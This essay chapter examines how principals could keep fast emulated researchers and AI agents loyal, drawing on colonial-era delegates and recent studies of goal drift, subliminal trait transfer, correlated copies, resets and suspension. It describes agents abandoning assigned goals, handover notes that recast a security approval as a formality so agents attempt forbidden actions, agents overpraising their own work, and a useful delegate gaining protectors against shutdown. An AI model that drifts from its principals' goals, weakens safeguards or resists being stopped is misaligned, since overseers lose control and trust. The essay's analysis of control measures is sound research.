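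djbinder argues that slightly wrong rules could have large effects, because small chemical changes in real brains do. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedative, impair the formation of memories, and a tiny inherited difference in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. By contrast, patients who have lost a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak. So an emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk sensibly and remain recognizable while its learning, emotions and personality changed, much as a person's can under long use of a drug.

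This is an inference from evidence about drugs and genes, and nobody has a human emulation to test it on. The most advanced whole-animal simulation djbinder found is of a tiny worm, and the simulated worm can't learn.

How far the emulation would change depends partly on whether the errors cancel out. Suppose a year of faulty learning shifts some trait, such as caution, by one unit. If the shift is equally likely to go either way each year, the typical distance from the starting point after fifty years is the square root of fifty, or about seven units. If it always goes the same way, the distance is fifty units. Drift in one direction seems more likely if the learning rule is wrong, since the emulation uses the same rule every time it learns something.

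The history of distant agents has no real counterpart to this. Drink may have changed William Lesk, but the merchants who lived with him could see him drinking and compare him with themselves. The emulation might not notice that anything was wrong, and its colleagues would be no help if they all learned by the same faulty rules.

An interview on the first day would probably miss the fault, because the emulation would have learned very little by then. The laboratory could run the emulation for a subjective year in 8.8 hours and interview it again, but would still need to know how much change to expect. The scan would probably have destroyed the original person's brain, and even if she were alive, she could not show how a year inside a computer would have changed her.

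Faulty learning also makes the historical comparison less useful. We can learn about emulations from the careers of company servants because emulations and servants share a human psychology. The less accurately an emulation copies that psychology, the less we can learn about it from those careers, including the ones that ended well.

### Does an upload stay loyal to its original?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post, is more optimistic. It treats emulation as proof that a faster, more capable mind can share the aims of a slower one, since a person's emulation would begin with the same family, friends and ambitions. The writer is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original. The writer thinks a stronger claim, that an emulation could share its original's aims almost perfectly, is roughly true of some people but not others.

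The support for this is mostly the writer's sense of how their own emulation would feel. The writer also expects that, without deliberate countermeasures, an emulation would tend to drift from its original's state of mind and would have to keep studying her just to understand her goals. The writer suspects that near-perfect agreement would usually decay into caring a little, or into something worse. The post also mentions running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything else until it goes insane, as a mistake that competent people would avoid.

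Even at a tenth of that speed, an emulation would have difficulty studying its original. She would live through 18 days while the emulation lived through fifty years, so it would soon run out of new things to learn about her. If the scan had killed her, the emulation would have only its memories and whatever records she left.

One reader replied that people's values change within ten years at ordinary speed, so a much faster copy would quickly diverge. The writer answered that people usually endorse how their values have changed. The reader thought this mostly showed that people judge their old values by their new ones. That seems right, and it is a good reason to judge a changed emulation by its principals' original aims.

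Even if the weaker claim were certain, it would do little to reassure a laboratory, because an emulation could carefully guard its original's life and still abandon the research. The stronger claim concerns what the original wants, which may differ from what the laboratory wants.

### AI agents that leave their goals

AI agents can depart from a goal even though they have no salary, career or foreign court to tempt them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage investments for a fictional firm. An initial instruction told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and e-mails then pressed it toward the other goal without ordering it to switch. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks, compared with a run without pressure.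 A fall from 80 percent to 60 percent would give a score of 0.2.

All four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under a simple instruction to maximize profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 under one to minimize emissions. A firmer instruction to ignore everything but the assigned goal reduced drift in every case.

While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to the helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty the models had learned in training. An e-mail about how the agent could help pension funds moved it further from its emissions goal than a blunt demand for profit did. This resembles the Jesuit case more than the private trader's, because the message gave the agent a reason it was already inclined to accept.

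In another test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step toward its main goal of cutting emissions, then return to that goal. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted badly after 16 simulated quarters of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64. The agents were worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

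To find the cause, the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length. The agents then drifted much less, so the length of the record could not be the main cause. Next, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' past replies with random text. Drift grew with the number of random replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behavior. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it remains tentative.

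Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave newer models the same job under several conditions.

| What the agents faced | Mostly followed the current official goal | Mostly did not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure from news and e-mails | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning |
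| A new official goal after 15 steps under the opposite one | GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning |
| A user's message that contradicted the official goal | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning |

The newer models resisted pressure well but were much less reliable when they inherited another agent's mistakes. Qwen3-235B gave up its goal, without any persuasion, after reading a record in which another agent had done so. People also pick up mistakes from others. In 1681 John Thorne, another of the Royal African Company's men, blamed his strange accounts partly on "bad customes" that other men had introduced at his post while he was away. A laboratory that replaced a drifting delegate and gave the new one its predecessor's notes could pass on the same problem.

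Unclear instructions also caused trouble. GPT-5-mini fell short of its goal until the researchers explicitly told it that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held. Menon and colleagues suggest that a model might be unsure what such an instruction requires, or might interpret it to suit preferences it already has. The men at Cape Coast Castle had much the same difficulty with Thelwall's letter about the roof.

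The results differed in a simulated emergency room, where the official goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, while messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients pushed the agents to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered well after taking over from an agent that had drifted. But an agent with a perfect score made sicker patients wait because they had no insurance, so a low drift score shows only that an agent followed its instructions.

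The researchers tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Arike and colleagues warned that their simulation was too simple to compare later models. The underlying models also stayed the same throughout each run, so any change was in the record the agent was reading, whereas an emulation's experiences would change the emulation itself.

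## Copying, comparing and resetting delegates

A saved copy of an emulation stays the same while the running one changes. A laboratory could save its emulated researcher's state on the first day and start fresh copies from that file whenever it wanted. No company or crown could do this with a servant. The East India Company had William Lesk preach every Friday for a summer before sending him to Surat, but it could not copy him, and he presumably knew that the company's leaders were judging him.

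The laboratory could start fifty copies of a candidate and give each a different trial. One might live alone for a year, another get an offer of money from a supposed rival, and another spend months with an AI system that flattered it. The laboratory would then give the job to a fifty-first copy, which would remember none of the trials. Once the work began, it could set several copies the same task, compare their answers, and keep the saved original to check them against. It could also reset a running copy before it had changed much, by replacing it with a fresh copy of an earlier saved state.

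The laboratory would learn less from these trials than their number suggests. If all fifty copies came through well, and the trials were independent, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of copies would go wrong. But copies of one person in one situation will mostly do the same thing, so fifty of them may amount to little more than one trial, and varying the situations matters more than adding copies. The trials also show only what happens while they last. To find out what five years of work does to a candidate, the laboratory has to let a copy work for about five years, and by then it might as well use that copy's results. It would be more practical to find out when copies start to change and schedule resets before then.

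Copying the file would cost almost nothing, but running the copies would be expensive on the hardware djbinder expects. At $40,000 an hour and five times human speed, running one copy for a subjective month would cost about $5.8 million. A trial of fifty copies for the same period would cost about $290 million.

### Shulman's case for stable copies

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that copying could produce any number of workers whose motives stay the same. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

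In this argument, every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties, so its makers can learn about future copies by testing a few of them with psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Experience might still change a copy's values. To prevent this, the copies agree to be deleted after a limited time, and fresh copies of the same saved state replace them. The makers can repeat this as often as they like, so they can have a very large workforce whose members are all deleted before their values have time to change.

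Much depends on whether anyone would agree to this, and Shulman thought that some people would. Someone who believes that psychological similarity is what matters in survival might regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening of drinking. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

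Apart from whether it would be right to delete a willing copy, relying on its consent has a practical weakness. The laboratory obtains consent from the saved state but relies on it at the end of the copy's working life, and a copy that has drifted may be the one most likely to change its mind.

Shulman imagined such copies staffing an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. They could uphold a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism." He also suggested that two hostile countries could admit each other's inspectors if the inspectors were regularly reset to a saved state, erasing their memory of any secrets they had seen.

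Other writers have described similar controls. Salamon, who proposed that a changed emulation could "reboot from disk," also imagined testing the same person repeatedly from the beginning and then placing them in a carefully limited role. She thought moral objections might prevent this. Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, described software that would reset a whole community and its surroundings if a chosen feature of it changed, such as who held power or which religion was dominant. He found the idea disturbing because it could keep a dictator in place indefinitely, though it could also protect human rights.

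If a laboratory resets one researcher at a time, the fresh copy joins colleagues who have already changed and may soon pick up their habits. Resetting everyone at once would solve this problem, but it would also erase what all of them had learned. An automatic reset must also be triggered by a change that software can detect. It is fairly easy to check who runs a community, but much harder to check whether a team still understands "safe" as its principals meant it.

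Some people have suggested that a ruler as able as Napoleon could have solved the problem of ruling at a distance by sending copies of himself to govern his provinces. A copy would start with his judgment and understand his orders as he meant them. Whether it would serve his aims depends on what they were. If Napoleon wanted good roads in Poland, he could trust a copy to build them, but if he wanted to be emperor, each copy would want that for itself.

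Edward Harrison, the East India Company director, would have been a poor choice to copy for Surat, because he had made his own fortune in India and the copy would have known how to make another. Shulman's superorganism avoids this problem only if its members care more about shared aims than about themselves. A copy that stayed in Surat for ten years would also have met the same brokers and lenders as anyone else, so the company would have needed to reset its copies as well as make them.

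### Hanson's reply

Hanson also expects most emulations to be short-lived copies, but in *Shulman On Superorgs* he rejected much of what Shulman concluded from this. His most important objection for a research laboratory is that if one central emulation allows only brief copies of itself, what they learn is lost with them and innovation suffers. Longer-lived copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind with all their skills. A laboratory that kept only the copy with the best average performance could end up with a researcher who was worse at each task than a specialist it had deleted.

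Hanson also doubted that a large mind keeps its values in a small, separate part. When parts of a mind adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. A laboratory could list every connection that differed between two copies of an emulation, but it would still have to work out which differences affected loyalty and which affected only a skill such as algebra.

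He was also skeptical about selecting for loyalty. Evolution and culture have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making human minds even more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. A laboratory that kept whichever copy questioned its instructions least might end up with a poor researcher.

Hanson also objected that even identical values do not guarantee good coordination, and that property rights, contracts and trade can let creatures with different values coordinate well. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life, including how it would end, before the copy existed. He observed that species and human organizations tend to achieve close agreement on values within a brain, a team or a firm, but much less across a nation. He accepted that workers copied from one highly trained emulation would find it somewhat easier to agree, but saw no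 reason to expect this to extend to a whole civilization.

The objection about scale has little force against a laboratory's plans, because a laboratory needs only a few reliable delegates. The objections about learning and hidden differences have much more force. In Hanson's picture of an emulation economy, most workers are near a peak of productivity that comes at a subjective age of 50 or more, and the short-lived copies inherit decades of training. This would suit a trade in which training mostly ends before the job begins, such as plumbing, where one experienced plumber could be copied for every leak. But a researcher's main job is to learn things nobody knew, and that learning can't be finished before the job begins.

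### Five years of learning, one month at a time

Suppose a problem needs five subjective years of learning. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation could complete that learning in about 44 hours. The laboratory decides to reset the emulation every subjective month, or about every 44 minutes. Each copy leaves handover notes, and its successor reads all the notes before adding anything.

Suppose reading about a discovery takes a tenth as long as making it. Once the notes contain five months of learning, a fresh copy spends half its month reading. Once they contain ten months, it would spend the entire month reading and have no time left to add anything. The limit is:

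most learning the notes can hold = time between resets × (time to discover ÷ time to read)

The same calculation gives the following results for longer intervals.

| Time between resets | Most learning the notes can hold | Work needed to accumulate five years of learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | Impossible |
| 6 months | 5 years | Gets ever closer without reaching it |
| 1 year | 10 years | 6.8 years |
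| 2 years | 20 years | 5.6 years |

Monthly resets could work only if a copy could absorb each previous month's learning in less than twelve hours. If it took six hours, five years of learning would take about seven years of work. Some knowledge can be absorbed this quickly. A mathematician can often read in an afternoon a proof that took someone months to find. A researcher's sense of which approaches are hopeless is harder to write down, and copies without it would keep repeating the same failed attempts.

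For longer jobs, Shulman proposed saving a new snapshot after the emulation had learned what it needed, and making the short-lived copies from that. The new snapshot would keep all the knowledge, including whatever nobody could put into notes, but also every other change from five years of work. The laboratory would have to test it for loyalty as if it were a new candidate. The laboratory could also save a snapshot every month. If it later discovered drift and could tell which snapshot was the last good one, it could go back to that one and lose only the work done since.

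Developers of AI agents already use resets, mostly to improve performance. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that agents lost coherence on long tasks as their working record filled up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tended to wrap up early when it expected to run out of room. Summarizing the record so the same agent could continue didn't fully solve this. Starting a fresh agent with structured handover notes did, but it made the system slower and more complicated. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so the engineer no longer used resets.

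Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, worked out when a chain of fresh agents should outperform a single agent. They gave a model a ledger to reconcile and measured how its accuracy fell as the record grew, and how much was lost at each handover. From these measurements they predicted that a chain of agents, each working for five steps, would do better than a single agent on tasks longer than about ten steps. The chain did better in all their tests, which used tasks of 20, 50 and 100 steps. These tests measured only accuracy on one task, and an agent can be accurate while pursuing the wrong goal.

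Handover notes can also weaken the principals' instructions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied cases in which one agent had correctly found a reason to stop, such as a missing security approval. The notes for the next agent often mentioned the approval but described it as a formality. In one set of trials, ordinary handover notes weakened the requirement every time, and the next agent tried to take the forbidden action 54 percent of the time. When the notes passed on the requirement directly, it never did. Sun and colleagues designed some of their conditions to put requirements at risk, so these rates don't show how often requirements are weakened or violated in everyday use. In another comparison, restoring a label that marked the problem as a reason to stop reduced forbidden actions from 81 percent to zero.

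A laboratory could therefore give every fresh copy the principals' original instructions word for word, but the rest of the notes would still influence it. Menon and colleagues tested agents that took over from a predecessor that had drifted from its goal, and found that recovery was harder after a longer record. When the predecessor, a GPT-4o mini agent, had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully to the main goal within ten steps. When the predecessor had spent 16 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning did so too.

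An emulation might be especially vulnerable to notes left by an earlier copy of itself, which would have thought as it did, found the same arguments persuasive and apparently spent years longer on the problem. If the earlier copy had concluded that its principals couldn't be trusted, the new copy would have better reasons than most readers to believe it.

### When copies drift together

Correlated drift happens when many copies drift together because they share an origin and similar experience. It is most dangerous when a laboratory counts on a majority of copies to outvote any that go wrong.

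Take ten delegates, each with a 10 percent chance of drifting. If the chances are independent, the probability that six or more of them drift is the sum, for every number k from six to ten, of

(number of ways to choose k of the ten) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ

This comes to about 0.015 percent, or once in 6,800 attempts. If whatever makes one delegate drift makes all ten drift, the probability is 10 percent, almost 700 times higher, even though each delegate is just as reliable as before.

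Real copies would probably fall between these extremes. Each delegate's 10 percent chance could come partly from a cause that affects all ten and partly from causes that affect only that delegate.

| Part of the 10 percent that comes from a shared cause | Chance that a majority drifts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.015% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.0% |
| 5 percentage points | 5.0% |
| All 10 percentage points | 10% |

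Even a small shared risk accounts for almost all the danger, and adding more copies can't reduce it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth, judged by how much its vote varies:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones.

Software engineers ran into this problem long before anyone could copy a programmer. They hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions that would vote on each answer. This works well if the versions fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which separately written versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar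 training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Later work found that voting could still be useful, but less so than its inventors had hoped.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with programs written by twelve AI models for 224 problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was less than 30 percent. Programming errors are different from drift, but copies of one emulation would have even more in common than two programmers from the same university, including any weakness that experience might bring out.

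### What a comparison can detect

When nine copies agree and one dissents, the laboratory doesn't know which side has drifted, since the dissenter may be the only one to have noticed a mistake. When all ten agree, either none has drifted or all have drifted in the same way, and comparing them can't show which.

The laboratory could learn more by giving the copies different experiences. It might keep two of them away from the AI system the others are studying. If only the copies that have talked to the system come to trust it, those conversations are probably the cause. But this method can't reveal the effect of something every copy has, such as a faulty learning rule.

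Copies may also be lenient judges of each other. The engineer at Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate agent used as a reviewer was also somewhat lenient at first and dismissed real problems it had found, but it did better once the engineer had tuned it to be skeptical.

The saved original can reveal a change that all ten workers share, because it has not had their experiences. If a fresh copy of the original answers the same questions as the workers, and their answers all differ from its answers in the same direction, the workers have changed. The fresh copy can also read their reasons and report whether it finds them acceptable. Its report is useful evidence about whether the change is insight or drift, because the fresh copy still has the aims the researcher had on the first day.

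A fresh copy can't judge reasons it doesn't understand, however. If the workers' conclusion rests on five years of study, the copy may need years to evaluate it, and by then it will have changed too. The workers would also know how to persuade it, since they all started as the same person. Karnofsky suggested that digital people could check their biases by having copies hear arguments presented in different ways. A laboratory could adapt this by giving some fresh copies the workers' real argument and others an equally polished argument for a claim the laboratory knew to be false. If the copies accepted both equally often, their approval would be very weak evidence that the real argument was sound.

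Consulting the original also won't reveal a fault it had from the start. If Rome could have saved a copy of Matteo Ricci as he was when he left Europe, and consulted it after the dispute over the Chinese rites broke out, the copy might well have sided with the Jesuits who allowed them. A fresh copy of a badly chosen researcher would likewise miss the fault.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

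Replacing a drifted AI agent may also fail because of what Cloud and co-authors called subliminal learning in a 2025 paper. In subliminal learning, one language model acquires a trait from another by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait.

In a typical experiment, researchers give a "teacher" model a liking for some animal and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains words, then train a "student," a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names the teacher's animal much more often than before. Cloud and co-authors also found that traits could pass through computer code and written reasoning. Their explanation depends on both models having started with the same internal settings. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject then tends to move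 the student's settings in the direction the teacher's had already moved.

A trait can pass to a student model even through training data that contradicts it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases written by a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, and the trait passed even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. A person checking the meaning of the paraphrases would have found nothing to remove.

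Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested a process very close to a series of resets. They trained a model to prefer owls and had it produce numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. That copy produced the numbers for the next fresh copy, and so on for ten generations. The trait weakened but survived all ten fresh starts. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer, the next generation in 56 percent of answers and the tenth in 21 percent. The original model never mentioned them. The researchers had picked two of their three chains because the models in them produced plenty of usable numbers, so the result may not hold for an average chain.

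Researchers have since disagreed about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that it depends on LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by adding a small adjustable part to a model and leaving the rest fixed. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also usually disappeared if the student's standing instructions during the test differed from those during training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two families of models.

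In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained a whole model, though a small one. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting settings, training data and designs. When teacher and student were copied from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting settings and saw their training data in a different order, 19 percent did, typically by less than one point. A laboratory could therefore reduce the risk by having a model of a different origin produce the training data, but this might not eliminate it.

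All of these experiments trained the student on the teacher's output. They don't show that an agent would pick up a hidden trait just by reading its predecessor's notes, which is how most handovers work. They also give no reason to think that an emulated researcher would come to love owls by reading columns of numbers, since a human brain doesn't learn by adjusting itself to reproduce every digit it sees. The danger is greatest for a laboratory that trains new agents on the work of old ones.

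Such a laboratory would have good reason to keep the original model. When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instruction they had used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls altogether, so an ordinary test would have found nothing. But its internal activity still differed from the original's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' had. The researchers then added the difference between a tenth-generation model and the original to the original, again without the instruction. At the strongest setting, the original mentioned owls in 19 percent of its answers, averaged over the three chains. They needed only the two models to make this change, but the result was easier to recognize because they already knew to look for owls.

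## Recall, suspension and return

The East India Company and the Spanish crown could not reset a governor who had drifted. One alternative was recall, which meant ordering him to stop work and come home to answer for his conduct. Recall removed him from the place where he was doing harm and brought him before a court or an employer. The prospect of recall could also restrain a governor years in advance, though how strongly depended on what usually happened to men who came home.

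### Warren Hastings on trial

In May 1782 the House of Commons resolved that the East India Company should recall Warren Hastings from Bengal. The directors agreed, but the company's shareholders overruled them, and Hastings stayed until he resigned and sailed in February 1785.

Two years later the Commons impeached him, sending charges to the House of Lords for trial. The trial opened in February 1788 and ended in April 1795, when the Lords acquitted him on every charge. One of the main charges concerned his conduct toward the raja of Benares, almost fourteen years earlier. His defense had cost him about £70,000, and the company helped him with a pension of £4,000 a year. A future governor could have learned from the trial that coming home might ruin him even if the Lords acquitted him, but he could not have learned which acts to avoid.

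Such trials were also very rare. In 1788 the Commons voted against impeaching Sir Elijah Impey, the former chief justice in Calcutta, and it never impeached another governor from India.

### The Spanish residencia

Spain routinely reviewed its officials when their terms ended. A judge came to the district, invited anyone to complain, questioned witnesses and went through the records. The official was supposed to stay in the district until the hearings were over, which is why the review was called the residencia. In principle he could not take another post until he had passed.

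*Funcionarios ante la justicia* (Jiménez Pelayo, 2009) follows 22 reviews of eighteenth-century district magistrates under the high court at Guadalajara, in Mexico. The court found two magistrates guilty and acquitted fifteen, and the final sentences of the other five are missing. The judges had thirty days for the hearings, but the high court could then take years. One magistrate, Manuel Baamonde, resigned in 1780. His review began six years later, in his absence, and was still unfinished seven years after that.

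Eighteen of the 22 faced charges. Many of the charges were for money owed to the crown, and an official could often settle those by paying. Harm to villagers was harder to prove. The people of Copala accused Matías de Villalvazo of taking their land and water, and said his servants tied people up to whip them. He was found to be a good minister because the villagers had not proved their case in the time allowed. In six of the reviews the judge was the magistrate's successor, who could expect a similar review in a few years and so had reason to be lenient.

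Powerful men could also get their fines reduced. Andújar Castillo (2019), in *Controlar sin reformar*, describes the prince of Esquilache, viceroy of Peru from 1615 to 1621, who faced 150 charges. In 1626 the judge fined him about 500,000 pesos, and the Council of the Indies in Spain cut this to about 57,000. By the review's estimate, he had carried off jewels and silver worth more than two million pesos, so the reduced fine was less than 3 percent of that amount, not counting any money he had to give back. The Council also cut the fine of the count of Baños, a later viceroy of Mexico, from about 400,000 pesos to under 30,000, and he went on to a distinguished career in the royal household.

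Andújar Castillo concludes that no conviction ever halted a career, even in lower posts. But *El juicio de residencia en Castilla e Indias en el Antiguo Régimen* (Heredia López, 2022), which surveys a wider range of research, reports demotions, lifelong bans from office and even death sentences. Andújar Castillo's claim probably holds for viceroys, who had relatives and patrons at court, but goes too far for lesser officials. Even they were rarely punished, though. Heredia López cites another historian's finding that Castilian magistrates passed the great majority of 1,394 reviews between 1558 and 1658.

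So many acquittals could mean that the prospect of review kept officials honest, or that dishonest officials passed too. The marquis of Castelfuerte, an eighteenth-century viceroy of Peru, passed with praise for his integrity. According to later research that Jiménez Pelayo recounts, Castelfuerte had taken payments for appointments and hidden the money, and the full size of his fortune came to light only thirteen years after his death. Jiménez Pelayo considers the residencia a good way to control officials, despite its faults. It collected debts and gave people somewhere to complain, but it seems to have been a weak threat to a rich official with friends in Madrid.

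### Three days to decide

Calling a fast mind "unable to be recalled" could mean that the order would come too late by the mind's own clock, that the mind has no ordinary life to return to, or that nobody has the practical power to stop it. A laboratory could face one of these problems without the others.

If the team suspects that its emulation has drifted and takes three days to agree on stopping it, the emulation lives through 8.2 years in that time at 1,000 times human speed, or fifteen days at five times human speed. Many employers need more than fifteen days to dismiss someone.

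Once the team has decided, it is in a far better position than London was. If the emulation runs on the laboratory's own computer, the team can suspend it (stop it and save its state).

| Step | Governor in Bengal | Emulation at 1,000 times human speed | Emulation at 5 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals take three days to decide | 3 days | 8.2 years | 15 days |
| The decision takes effect | About half a year, by ship | 17 minutes, if it takes one real second | 5 seconds |

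The slow steps are noticing that something is wrong and deciding what to do about it. The delegate's opportunity to do damage is:

time left to act = (time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out) × speed ratio

If the team reviews the work every Friday, an emulation that drifts just after one review has a week until the next. If the team then takes three days to decide what to do, the emulation has ten real days, or about 27 years of its own time at 1,000 times human speed. Stopping the computer a second sooner would shorten that by 17 minutes.

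Principals were slow to decide in the past too. Almost three years passed between the Commons' resolution and Hastings's departure, and the British government censured Frere in March 1879 but did not recall him until August 1880. The time taken by sea travel accounted for only part of either delay.

The laboratory has an option that London lacked. It can suspend the emulation as soon as anyone is worried and then take as long as it likes to decide what to do, because the emulation experiences nothing while suspended. Ten false alarms a year, at three days each, would delay research by thirty days, which is 8 percent of the year's work, and a rival would gain only those thirty days. A team that counted the loss as 82 subjective years, at 1,000 times human speed, might wrongly reject the precaution over a small delay.

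Suspension can't take back results that people have already used. The team would also need to hear the emulation's explanation, and should slow it to human speed first. Otherwise the emulation would have almost 17 minutes to prepare for every second of the conversation.

### Home after twenty years, a week later

Hastings had wanted since boyhood to buy back Daylesford, an English estate his family had lost. He bought it in 1788, the year his trial opened. He still wanted to live there after spending most of 35 years in India, with a few years in England in between.

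An emulation could come home by slowing to human speed and talking with its family through a screen, or perhaps through a robot body. At 1,000 times human speed, twenty subjective years take 7.3 days, so a daughter who was six when her father's emulation started work would still be six. A company servant who came back after twenty years, by contrast, might find his parents dead and his children grown.

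The emulation would have lived and changed for twenty years without the daughter, who would still expect the father she knew a week earlier. If the original man had survived the scan, he would still be living in the house, with the job and the marriage that the emulation remembered as its own. If the scan had killed him, his family would have to decide whether the emulation was him.

Slowing down would also separate the emulation from its colleagues. If they kept running at 1,000 times human speed, they would live through 2.7 years during each day it spent with its family. After decades with them, it might think of the team as home and of the order to return as exile. Nobody knows whether a person would feel this way, because nobody has ever lived through decades away from their family while only days passed for the family.

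A distant return is also a weak restraint. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a person cares 5 percent less about an event for each year they must wait. A reunion five years away then keeps 77 percent of its weight, and one fifty years away keeps 8 percent. For the laboratory staff, those waits would last two days and eighteen days, and both reunions might seem soon.

More frequent visits would help, but they would take time from the emulation's research. A subjective year takes 8.8 hours, so a three-hour dinner with the family once in each subjective year would reduce that research by about a quarter, and the family would have to attend two of these dinners a day.

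Principals may also put off the return themselves. Andújar Castillo found that from 1680 the Spanish crown secretly gave several viceroys a second three-year term before they had served the first, which spared them a review between the two. A laboratory in a race would also have reasons to give a productive emulation another decade, and after a few extensions the emulation would have little reason to believe the return would ever happen.

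An emulation that no longer missed anyone might still care what its principals thought of it, and then the prospect of answering their questions could restrain it. Suspension alone would be a poor substitute for questioning, because a suspended emulation would experience no time passing, unlike Hastings, who lived through seven years of his trial. The threat of suspension would deter an emulation only if it cared about what it would miss or feared that nobody would start it again.

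An AI agent never had this restraint, so its good conduct has to come from its training or from checks on its work.

### Who could stop it

In 1776 Hastings's agent in London offered Hastings's resignation to the directors, and they accepted it. When the news reached Calcutta in June 1777, Hastings denied that the agent had authority to resign for him. General John Clavering, the senior member of his council, tried to take over the government, and for a few days both men claimed to be in charge. The directors depended on people in Calcutta to carry out their decision, and the Supreme Court there ruled in favor of Hastings.

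An emulation that runs on its principals' own computer has no such people to appeal to, because whoever controls the machine can stop it without its agreement. If another company owns the hardware or partners hold copies, the principals must persuade somebody else to act, and may fail, as the directors failed with their shareholders in 1782.

Even principals who control every machine may find it hard to stop a delegate they depend on. Suppose a hospital relies on an emulation for its treatment plans, and the staff no longer know how to make their own. Stopping the emulation would hurt patients that day, while the harm from leaving it running would be in the future and only suspected. Baños needed friends at court to protect him, but a useful mind could acquire protectors just by doing its job. AI agents could acquire them as easily as emulations could, and neither would have to plan it. Principals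 would learn more about whether they could do without a delegate by suspending it for a few days than by studying a diagram of who controls the machines.

### Is it wrong to stop a person?

If an emulation is a person, its principals may wrong it by suspending, resetting or deleting it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making such minds safe can conflict with treating them well. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe and useful, the company deceives her about where she is, erases her memories, returns her to earlier states and deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad describe ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, including destruction and confinement. They don't think ethical treatment is impossible, but they think the company has to justify each of these acts.

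Bradley and Saad reject self-defense as a justification for the company's deletion of copies. They argue that many of the copies are too confused to threaten anyone, and they compare deleting the capable ones to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could someday cause a catastrophe. They add that if Emma is more dangerous than any scientist, her makers knowingly created that danger.

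This is a strong argument against deletion, but a much weaker one against suspending an emulation for three days on evidence that it has drifted. Suspension destroys nothing, and most people accept that a government may briefly quarantine someone who has done no wrong. Bradley and Saad would point out that an innocent prisoner is wronged however pleasant the prison, which is a reason to keep any suspension short and to require evidence for it.

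The greater danger is that a suspension never ends. Because storing an emulation is so much cheaper than running it, a laboratory could put off a restart for decades while still intending to do it. A person who is never restarted has lost as much as one who was deleted, apart from the chance that the laboratory will change its mind. Bradley and Saad raise a similar doubt about backups, asking what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys them.

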